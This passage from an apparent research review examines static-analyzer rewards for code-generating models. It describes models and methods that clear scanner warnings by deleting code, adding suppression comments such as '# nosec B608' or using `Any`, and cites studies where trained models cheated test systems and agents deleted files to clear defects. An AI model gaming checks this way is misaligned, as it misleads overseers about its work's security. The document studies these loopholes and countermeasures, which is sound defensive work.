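The sample is small, so CodeQL's two catches out of 21 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The labels are also debatable. In an example from elsewhere in the paper, the task asks for a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. The model's function runs whatever script the caller names, and CodeQL accepts it. Dai and colleagues count this as a missed command injection because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands, but the task asked for a function that runs the script.

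Tasks that ask for single functions probably explain part of CodeQL's low catch rate, because it may find no data from outsiders in them, as with `find_user`. It might do better on complete applications, but most of the training experiments also used short, isolated programs, so the low rate is the relevant one for them.

### Clean programs that no longer work

For the joint pass rate, Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if all three scanners accepted it. On BigCodeBench, every method except CodeGuard+ tended to lower this rate, and PromSec more than halved it for two of the models. Separate scores can mislead, as with GPT-3.5-Turbo. PromSec raised its security scores under two scanners by about nine points, but the share of its programs that passed all their tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the joint pass rate fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

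They also proposed a score, SAFE, that gives partial credit for function:

```
SAFE = secure × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here `secure` is 1 for a clean program and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of tests the program passes. A clean program that passes half its tests scores 0.38, while an empty program that passes none scores 0. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score fell from 0.44 to 0.38, so the loss did not come only from programs that failed a single test.

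The published version adds significance tests. On BigCodeBench, 15 of 21 changes in the joint pass rate were statistically significant, and most of those were decreases. On SecCodePLT+, only 2 of 21 were significant. Even GPT-4o passed all the tests on just 8.7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, so there was little functionality to lose. Dai and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to hard tasks, but another model wrote the test inputs, so some tests may check for behaviour that isn't specified in the prompt.

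The researchers then looked at what had gone wrong in DeepSeek-Coder's programs for BigCodeBench. The published percentages imply that the unmodified model wrote 368 working programs, 146 with a scanner warning and 222 without. The table shows how many programs from each group ended up broken but free of warnings under each method. The middle column covers the flagged programs that broke, which the researchers inspected by hand.

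| Method | Flagged and working, now clean and broken | Of these, relevant code removed | Clean and working, now clean and broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 of 146 | 52 (75%) | 132 of 222 (59%) |
| SafeCoder | 20 of 146 | 12 (60%) | 63 of 222 (28%) |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 of 146 | 21 (68%) | 88 of 222 (40%) |
| PromSec | 63 of 146 | 58 (92%) | 155 of 222 (70%) |

One task was to create a number of text files, each containing a random digit. The original program worked but didn't restrict where it could create a directory. The CodeGuard+ version kept the imports, the function's first line and its return statement but dropped everything in between, which left nothing for a scanner to flag. In other cases the model repeated a single word or ignored the task. Five of SafeCoder's 20 cases still contained a vulnerability that all three scanners had missed.

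Dai and colleagues conclude that the methods achieve much of their security by removing vulnerable code. But the last column shows that between 28% and 70% of those 222 programs broke even though they had no warnings to remove. Much of the missing code may have disappeared because the methods made the model worse at programming in general, and the scanners rewarded its absence in either case.

None of the four methods trained a model with a scanner's verdict as its reward, so the study shows which programs a scanner score favours, but not what a model would learn from training on it. PromSec comes closest to optimising the score, because it keeps revising code until it passes the scanner, and it had the highest share of removed code. In the C++ repair experiment, a model that was trained on a generic check also removed code.

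The methods also made some secure programs insecure, about 4% of them on BigCodeBench and 7% on SecCodePLT+. For example, with CodeGuard+, Qwen2.5-Coder replaced a safe way of copying a spreadsheet with a shell command built from the file names.

### Flaws that leave nothing to match

A missing authorization check is as hard for a scanner to spot as a missing password salt. Suppose a website calls this function whenever a visitor asks to delete a note, and checks nothing beforehand:

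```python
def delete_note(conn: sqlite3.Connection, note_id: int) -> None:
    conn.execute("DELETE FROM notes WHERE id = ?", (note_id,))
```

The query uses a placeholder, so there is no SQL injection. But the function doesn't check whether the note belongs to the visitor, so anyone can delete anyone's notes. Fixing this requires passing in the visitor's identity and adding a condition on the owner to the query. To detect the problem, a rule would need information about who is allowed to delete what. That information is part of the specification, which generic checks don't use.

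Rahman and colleagues measured how much such flaws matter by running security tests on programs from 12 models. Typical flaws included missing validation, authorization and salts. Of the 38,774 working programs, 37.4% were insecure. The four analyzers caught only 15% of these and also gave a relevant warning for 12% of the secure ones. Discarding every program with such a warning would have reduced the insecure share only to about 36.6%.

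For training, it matters more whether the analyzers can rank several answers to the same prompt, since that is how GRPO uses a reward. Rahman and colleagues took sets of six samples that included at least one secure and one insecure working program, and picked the program with the fewest relevant warnings. The pick was secure 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick. A security reward based on these analyzers would therefore have given the model almost no information about security on these tasks.

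Part of the problem lies in the samples. For 86% of the insecure working programs, all other samples from the same model for the same task, at the same randomness setting, were also insecure. Such a group has no secure program for GRPO to reinforce, even with a perfect checker.

Some of the analyzers' misses were also unavoidable, because certain security tests enforce limits that aren't in the prompt and that nobody could infer from the code. But the analyzers also missed many flaws that could be found in the code. Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model score each token of a finished program twice, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. Where a check is missing, the security reviewer gives a lower probability to the code that follows, because it would have written the check first. Choosing the program with the smallest drop of this kind yielded secure code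 74.3% of the time. Simply asking the same model whether the code was vulnerable did just as well, at 74.2%.

These scores might make a better reward than an analyzer's warnings, but Rahman and colleagues trained no model with them.

A reward based on scanner rules would give the same score to the safe and unsafe versions of `delete_note`. Training on that reward could teach a model to use placeholders everywhere without changing how it handles authorization.

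### Static verdicts against working attacks

One comparison makes static analysis look far more reliable. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attacking and reviewing models against each other. The attacking models edited copies of real applications to complete a development task, sometimes hiding a flaw in the change. The reviewing models tried to spot the flaw. For each edit, an automated system built the application, ran its tests and tried a prepared attack. A static analyzer also examined the edits, but its verdict did not affect the reward.

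On 600 of these edits, the analyzer and the attacks agreed 91% of the time:

| Analyzer's verdict | Attack worked | No working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 390 | 35 |
| Clean | 19 | 156 |

The analyzer passed 175 edits, of which 19 (11%) were exploitable. It flagged 425, of which 35 (8%) had no working exploit. It flagged 95% of the exploitable edits and 18% of the others.

More than two thirds of these edits were exploitable because the experiment called for planted flaws, so they are not like ordinary code. If only 5% of edits were exploitable and the analyzer's catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one warning in five would be correct and about 0.3% of clean results would be wrong.

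The choice of flaws also favoured the analyzer. Pahwa and colleagues used known types of weakness for which they already had an attack, and planted them in places they had selected in advance. They found many of these places with the same list of dangerous calls that supplied the analyzer's patterns. The list could not identify places for flaws such as missing authorization, so a language model proposed those.

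The attacks are also an imperfect standard because each one tested for a single type of weakness, so an edit that survived could still have had another flaw.

Finally, the attacking models were not rewarded for getting past the analyzer. The 11% figure was therefore measured with an analyzer that no model had trained against, and it could rise if the analyzer's verdict became the reward.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

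*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* found an equally wide range of flagging rates within one study. Where the tasks came with security tests, 62–87% of working programs failed at least one, and analyzers flagged only 4–6% of the programs that failed. On a benchmark of complete applications, Semgrep flagged 32% of the exploitable applications written by one DeepSeek model. The rate rose to 80–94% on tasks that researchers had chosen because analyzers flagged solutions to them.

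| Sample | Tool | Unsafe programs caught | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs for tasks with security tests | Several analyzers | 4–6% | Not given |
| 42 programs from Mistral with SVEN | CodeQL | 10% | 0% |
| The same 42 programs | Bandit | 14% | 10% |
| The same 42 programs | Bearer | 43% | 29% |
| Working programs from 12 models | Four analyzers together | 15% | 12% |
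| Complete applications | Semgrep | 32% | Not given |
| Tasks chosen because analyzers flag them | Several analyzers | 80–94% | Not given |
| Edits with planted flaws | Pattern-based analyzer | 95% | 18% |

The studies used different tools and standards of proof, so small differences in this table mean little. But both of the very high catch rates come from samples in which an analyzer, or the patterns behind one, helped choose the flaws. Catch rates were much lower in the other samples.

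Many training sets have the same bias. SafeSQL, for instance, consists entirely of database tasks, where the main danger is a flaw that REAL's detector has rules for. A scanner reward should work best on such tasks, so good results there are poor evidence about tasks chosen without a scanner in mind. Even when a warning is correct, removing the flagged pattern may not make the program secure, because it may have other weaknesses that the scanner doesn't report.

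### Grading with a tool that training did not use

An evaluator that had no role in training should rate a model's code as safer if the model has learned to write safer code, but not if it has only learned one tool's rules. The SecureCodeRL pilot can't tell which happened, because Sijwali and Saha used Bandit both as the training penalty and as the main security measure.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a scanner alone and then tested its programs' security by running them. Two reward experiments come closer, with mixed results. PurpCode's gain was large under CodeQL, which its training had not used, but small on a benchmark that ran the programs. In the rerun of REAL, hidden tests confirmed most of the 7B model's result but much less of the 3B model's. Both experiments also rewarded working code, either in the same reward or on separate prompts.

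The repair experiment by Le and colleagues is a related test that involves no training. They tested four kinds of feedback, including the source-code judge's, as GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs for the 119 tasks in CWEval. Hidden tests then measured how many programs both worked and were secure.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON (attacks the program and checks what it does) | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
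| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| Language model writing security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's gain was small, about eight tasks, but the hidden tests confirmed all of it. That fits the hand-checked sample, where CodeQL missed most flaws and raised no false alarms. Its few warnings are worth following, and a model gains little by exploiting a tool that already accepts most programs. But five rounds of revision by a fixed model test a checker much less severely than thousands of training updates do, so the result doesn't show that CodeQL would stay reliable as a reward.

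When Le and colleagues used FALCON for training, they scored unclear cases as secure. They reasoned that repeated false alarms would penalise correct code and push the model towards defensive programs that work less well. Yao and colleagues made the opposite choice for REAL and accepted extra false alarms. The case for avoiding false alarms is stronger for tools like the four analyzers that Rahman and colleagues tested, which flagged secure programs almost as often as insecure ones.

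Another way to test for real learning is to grade with the same tool but different rules. Sun and colleagues edited six models using examples of nine CWE types, then used CodeQL to grade the models on those nine types and on 17 others that share no CodeQL rules with them. The table shows the change in percentage points for UltraEdit, the editing method with the best overall balance of security and function, averaged over three levels of randomness. The last column is the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt.

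| Model | Secure, edited types | Secure, other types | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | +7.6 | +15.5 | −9.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +2.8 | +7.6 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +3.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

On types of flaw they weren't trained on, the models improved by about 3.5 points on average, but all of that improvement came from the two models that lost much of their programming ability. The security score doesn't depend on whether programs work, so a model can raise it by writing simpler, less useful code. The average gain therefore may not reflect general learning about security. The four models that kept their ability improved on the types of flaw they were trained on and stayed about the same on the rest.

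A second editing method, DINM, improved all six models on the other types, again by about 3.5 points on average, but lowered all six HumanEval scores. The Llama models gained the most, but they solved far fewer HumanEval problems afterwards.

These models learned from human fixes, not from a scanner's reward, and the other 17 types had only 29 test prompts. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect a model rewarded for satisfying one set of rules to avoid flaws those rules don't cover.

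## Suppressed warnings and other ways to pass a check

Most static analyzers let programmers switch off individual warnings. A model can do the same, so its code can also pass a scan while containing a flaw that the scanner recognises.

### One warning, cleared in two ways

The table shows Bandit's response to three versions of the query from `find_user`:

| Version | Code | Bandit's output | Open to injection? |
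|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `conn.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")` | Warning B608 | Yes |
| Fixed | `conn.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))` | None | No |
| Suppressed | `conn.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")  # nosec B608` | None | Yes |

The comment in the last row makes Bandit leave out the warning. A reward that counts warnings therefore gives the fixed and suppressed versions the same score.

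Adding ordinary unit tests to the reward catches trivial programs but not suppressed warnings. The suppressed version behaves exactly like the original, so it still finds "alice" and passes. Under REAL's combined reward, with Bandit in place of its detector, the original would score 0.5 and the other two versions would each score 1.

An annotation can silence a rule for a whole function or class, and a configuration setting can turn it off for the whole project. Some languages also have built-in types, such as `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript, that switch off most type checking for a value. If the temperature converter that Yao and colleagues describe declared its temperature as `Any` instead of text, mypy would stop reporting the impossible division, but the program would still crash when it received text.

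*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) reviews open-source tools and finds that some AI security tools obey suppression comments in the code they scan.

### Why programmers suppress warnings

Tool builders added warning suppression largely to deal with false alarms, as *Quieting the Static* (2023) explains. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 Pylint suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every six code files.

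They also used some of these projects, and a set of student projects in Java and JavaScript, to study why programmers suppressed warnings or decided not to fix them. False alarms made up 34% of the reasons. In another 27%, the programmer agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, often to keep a naming convention. A further 21% came from poor configuration, such as a limit on function complexity that was far too strict. Most of these warnings were about style and maintenance, so the shares may differ for security scanners.

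Suppressions can also hide more than the programmer intended. In ten of the Python projects, 51% of the suppressions no longer hid any warning, but some of them could hide new warnings later. One comment at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more.

### What coding agents do with warnings

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that suppresses some warnings on purpose. It reads the code and the rule's documentation to decide whether a warning is real, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false alarms. In one Java example, the analyzer recommended deleting a field that seemed unused. A library used the field to generate code, so deleting it would have broken the program.

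The researchers gave the agent 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects, and it judged 30.4% of them to be false alarms. They checked 291 of its decisions by hand, one for each rule, and agreed with 91.8%.

The agent accepts a change only if the project still builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the tests pass. A suppression almost always meets these conditions, whether or not the warning was real, so the agent's initial decision is the only real protection against a wrong suppression. If its error rate was the same across all 1,000 warnings and every error was a real warning that it took for a false alarm, about 82 of its 304 suppressions would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because the agent would also have taken some false alarms for real warnings.

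CodeCureAgent is told to suppress false alarms, so it doesn't show whether agents would misuse suppressions on their own. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary work. It compares 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents with 269 from people, all involving types in TypeScript. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 for people. They also more often used two other features that bypass type checks.

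It is hard to tell whether the agents were trying to silence the type checker. They used more advanced type features of every kind, including ones that make code safer, and larger pull requests would also raise the counts. The agents also differed, with GitHub Copilot removing `any` more often than it added it and Cursor adding it about 2.5 times for each removal. Some of this use of `any` may just be habit. In *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (2025), GPT-4o filled in missing types and often chose `Any` where the original programmers had written something more specific.

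Lee and colleagues also found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of people's. They suggest that type problems from agents may sometimes get through more easily. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of people's, so most of people's pull requests were presumably still undecided. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people.

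The clearest evidence of agents clearing problems without fixing them involves deletion, not suppression. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests, mostly violations of a project's own rules, and asked three Claude models to repair them, with 125 attempts per model. When the models had to find the defects themselves, some runs cleared every defect but deleted or emptied a newly added file: 13 for Haiku 4.5, 31 for Sonnet 5.5 and 44 for Fable 5.1. A score based only on whether the defects were gone would have given Fable 80%, but Fable both cleared the defects and kept the new files in only 45% of runs.

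Telling the models where the defects were did not reliably stop this. With findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, but with its separate check for deleted files turned off, the numbers were 19, 29 and 17. (Wynter's company sells the checker.)

Another failure came from relying too much on the checker. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time without the checker.

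### Would training teach a model to suppress warnings?

Searches in October 2026 found no report of a model learning to suppress warnings because its reward came from a type checker or style checker, so this is still a prediction.

In two earlier experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded models for passing mypy, and Ouyang and colleagues rewarded them for high Pylint scores. Both tools normally obey suppression comments. Mypy pass rates rose sharply in the first experiment, but the rates don't show how many of the passing programs relied on `Any` or on a comment to ignore an error. Counting suppression comments and uses of `Any` in the trained models' output would show how common they were in these experiments.

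Models are likely to suppress some warnings. Suppression comments are common in public code, so models have probably seen many examples. A suppression is also only a few tokens long and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so it may be easier to learn than a separate fix for each kind of flaw.

Conditioning a model's outputs exactly on passing the check would increase suppressed warnings only slightly. If the check flags 70% of a model's programs, 29% are clean and 1% contain a suppression, conditioning raises the suppressed share from 1% to about 3%. But training can go much further than conditioning, as it did when the C++ repair model learned to delete code.

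The risk is probably highest on tasks the model can't do properly. Suppose GRPO samples eight programs, of which seven are flagged and one passes by suppressing the warning. The one that passes scores +2.65. If four of the flagged programs had real fixes instead, it would score only +0.77. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write fast programs for graphics chips, describes the same problem. When a weak model couldn't write a correct program, its cheating attempts were likely the only ones to earn a reward, so training reinforced them strongly.

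However, the reward cannot reinforce suppressing warnings if no sample contains a suppression. A model may also learn the real fix first when that fix is easy, such as using a placeholder in a database query.

### The nearest evidence from unit tests

Research on unit tests shows that training can teach a model to fool a checker. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. The reward came mainly from a test system that a program could manipulate into reporting a pass. The researchers also ran the same tests on a stricter system, but only to audit the results.

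In one set of runs, the prompt described ways to manipulate the tests. The models' pass rates rose on the weak system but stayed near zero on the strict one. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In another set, the prompts didn't mention cheating, but the models had trained on documents about the test system, and all four still learned to cheat.

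These experiments resemble suppression in that the models knew about a loophole and the reward didn't penalise using it. But the researchers made sure the models knew about it, and they chose hard problems on which honest attempts rarely earned a reward, whereas many warnings are much easier to fix.

### Testing the checker before training

A developer can look for loopholes before training begins. Ray did this by fuzzing, or testing software on many automatically generated inputs. He started with simple tasks and known correct answers, then altered the answers in ways that might fool a checker. For example, he put the correct number somewhere in the text but gave a different final answer. He ran each answer through two checkers, one with deliberate bugs and one that was stricter, and recorded where they disagreed.

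The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to another program) and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter checkers accepted none of them. These rates are weak evidence of how often real checkers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the alterations to exploit them. But when he tested an existing tool for checking mathematics answers, it accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong under his stricter rules.

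He then tested whether a simple learner would exploit the bugs. The learner chose from a fixed set of answer templates and kept a number for each. In every round, it sampled some templates, received the checker's rewards and raised the numbers of those that had done well. This is tabular learning, a very basic form of reinforcement learning, and it used no language model.

| Task and checker used as the reward | Average reward | Accepted by the strict checker |
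|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, buggy | 0.97 | 17% |
| Arithmetic, strict | 0.91 | 91% |
| Tool calls, buggy | 1.00 | 18% |
| Tool calls, strict | 0.92 | 92% |

Like Ray's template search, this learner found the checker's bugs from the reward alone. But it only chose among ready-made answers, many of which already exploited a bug, while a language model has to write the exploit itself. Ray also notes that the experiment can't show how often a trained neural network would do this.

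The testing method transfers to scanners more easily than the numbers do. A developer could take programs with known flaws, edit each one by suppressing the warning, changing a type to `Any` or deleting the flagged code, and then see whether the reward rises. Any edit that raises the reward but breaks the program or leaves it no safer is a loophole to close before training.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

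Each way of clearing a warning needs a different response:

| Way to clear the warning | Would ordinary unit tests catch it? | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression comment or annotation | No | Run the scanner with suppressions turned off |
| `Any` or a similar escape | Usually not | Report each use, or charge for it |
| Changed configuration | No | Restore the original settings before scoring |
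| Deleted code | Only if a test runs that code | Add tests or check for deletions |

Ignoring suppression comments is usually the simplest option. Bandit, for example, has a setting that makes it report warnings despite them. Programmers can still use suppressions in their own work, because the setting only has to apply when the scanner calculates the reward.

The drawback is that the model can no longer suppress a false alarm and has to change code that may be fine, as in the Java example where following the analyzer's advice would have broken the program. If CodeCureAgent's classifications were roughly right, this would apply to about 30% of the warnings in its test. GRPO limits the harm when every sample for a prompt triggers the same false alarm, because the penalty then cancels out. When only some samples trigger it, training pushes the model towards the samples that don't, even if they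 are worse in some way the reward doesn't measure.

**Locking the configuration** matters most for agents that can edit a whole project. Wynter made the project's rule files read-only. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes similar protection for test files, which its developers isolated and restored so that the agent's changes couldn't affect the score. The settings have to be sensible before they are locked, because the model will learn to satisfy even a complexity limit that is far too strict.

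**Penalizing each suppression** still lets the model suppress a warning when there is a good reason, but the size of the penalty is hard to set. If a program with a suppressed warning received a reward of 0.8, as a refusal did in PurpCode, the model would get a higher average reward by suppressing the warning whenever its chance of actually fixing the problem was below 80%.

A small penalty for suppressions has even less effect under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. If seven samples are flagged and the eighth contains a suppression, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.8 or 0.1. The penalty has to cancel the whole reward to remove the incentive in such a group, but then a justified suppression earns no more than an unaddressed warning.

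Developers have used related penalties against other forms of cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lowers the reward for particular tokens when an agent's actions match a high-risk pattern. *Kevin* gives no reward to any answer that contains operations from the library the model was supposed to replace. A similar ban on suppressions would be easy to enforce, but it would penalise justified ones too.

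**Adding a second checker** can help because analyzers often use different suppression comments. A comment written for Bandit may have no effect on another scanner, which will report the flaw if it has a rule for it. But one scanner often misses flaws that another finds, and a model could learn to write both comments.

The second checker could instead be a language model that judges whether each suppression is justified. CodeCureAgent's accuracy suggests that this could work, but no model was being rewarded for misleading its judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models recognise reward hacking in 517 records of coding work. The cheating included misuse of type hints. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when comparing several records and 45% when shown one at a time. Random guessing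 would score about 50% on an evenly split set, so the judge could miss many bad suppressions or penalise good ones.

None of these experiments measures how well any countermeasure reduces suppressions. The closest is Wynter's test of a deletion check, which reports any newly added file that the agent removes. The table compares 125 runs per model with and without the check. A repair counted as successful only if it compiled and kept the feature.

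| Model | Feature removed, check off | Feature removed, check on | Successful repair, check off | Successful repair, check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19 runs | 7 runs | 54% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 29 runs | 2 runs | 70% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 runs | 0 runs | 85% | 93% |

The check sharply reduced deletions and raised the repair rate for all three models, although Fable's gain could be due to chance. It also made each run 13–42% more expensive because the agents had more work to do. These were fixed models responding to feedback, so the result doesn't show whether the check would still work as part of a training reward. Even in this setting, the agent kept the file but deleted the function that broke the rule in eight Python repairs, and the check didn't detect this.
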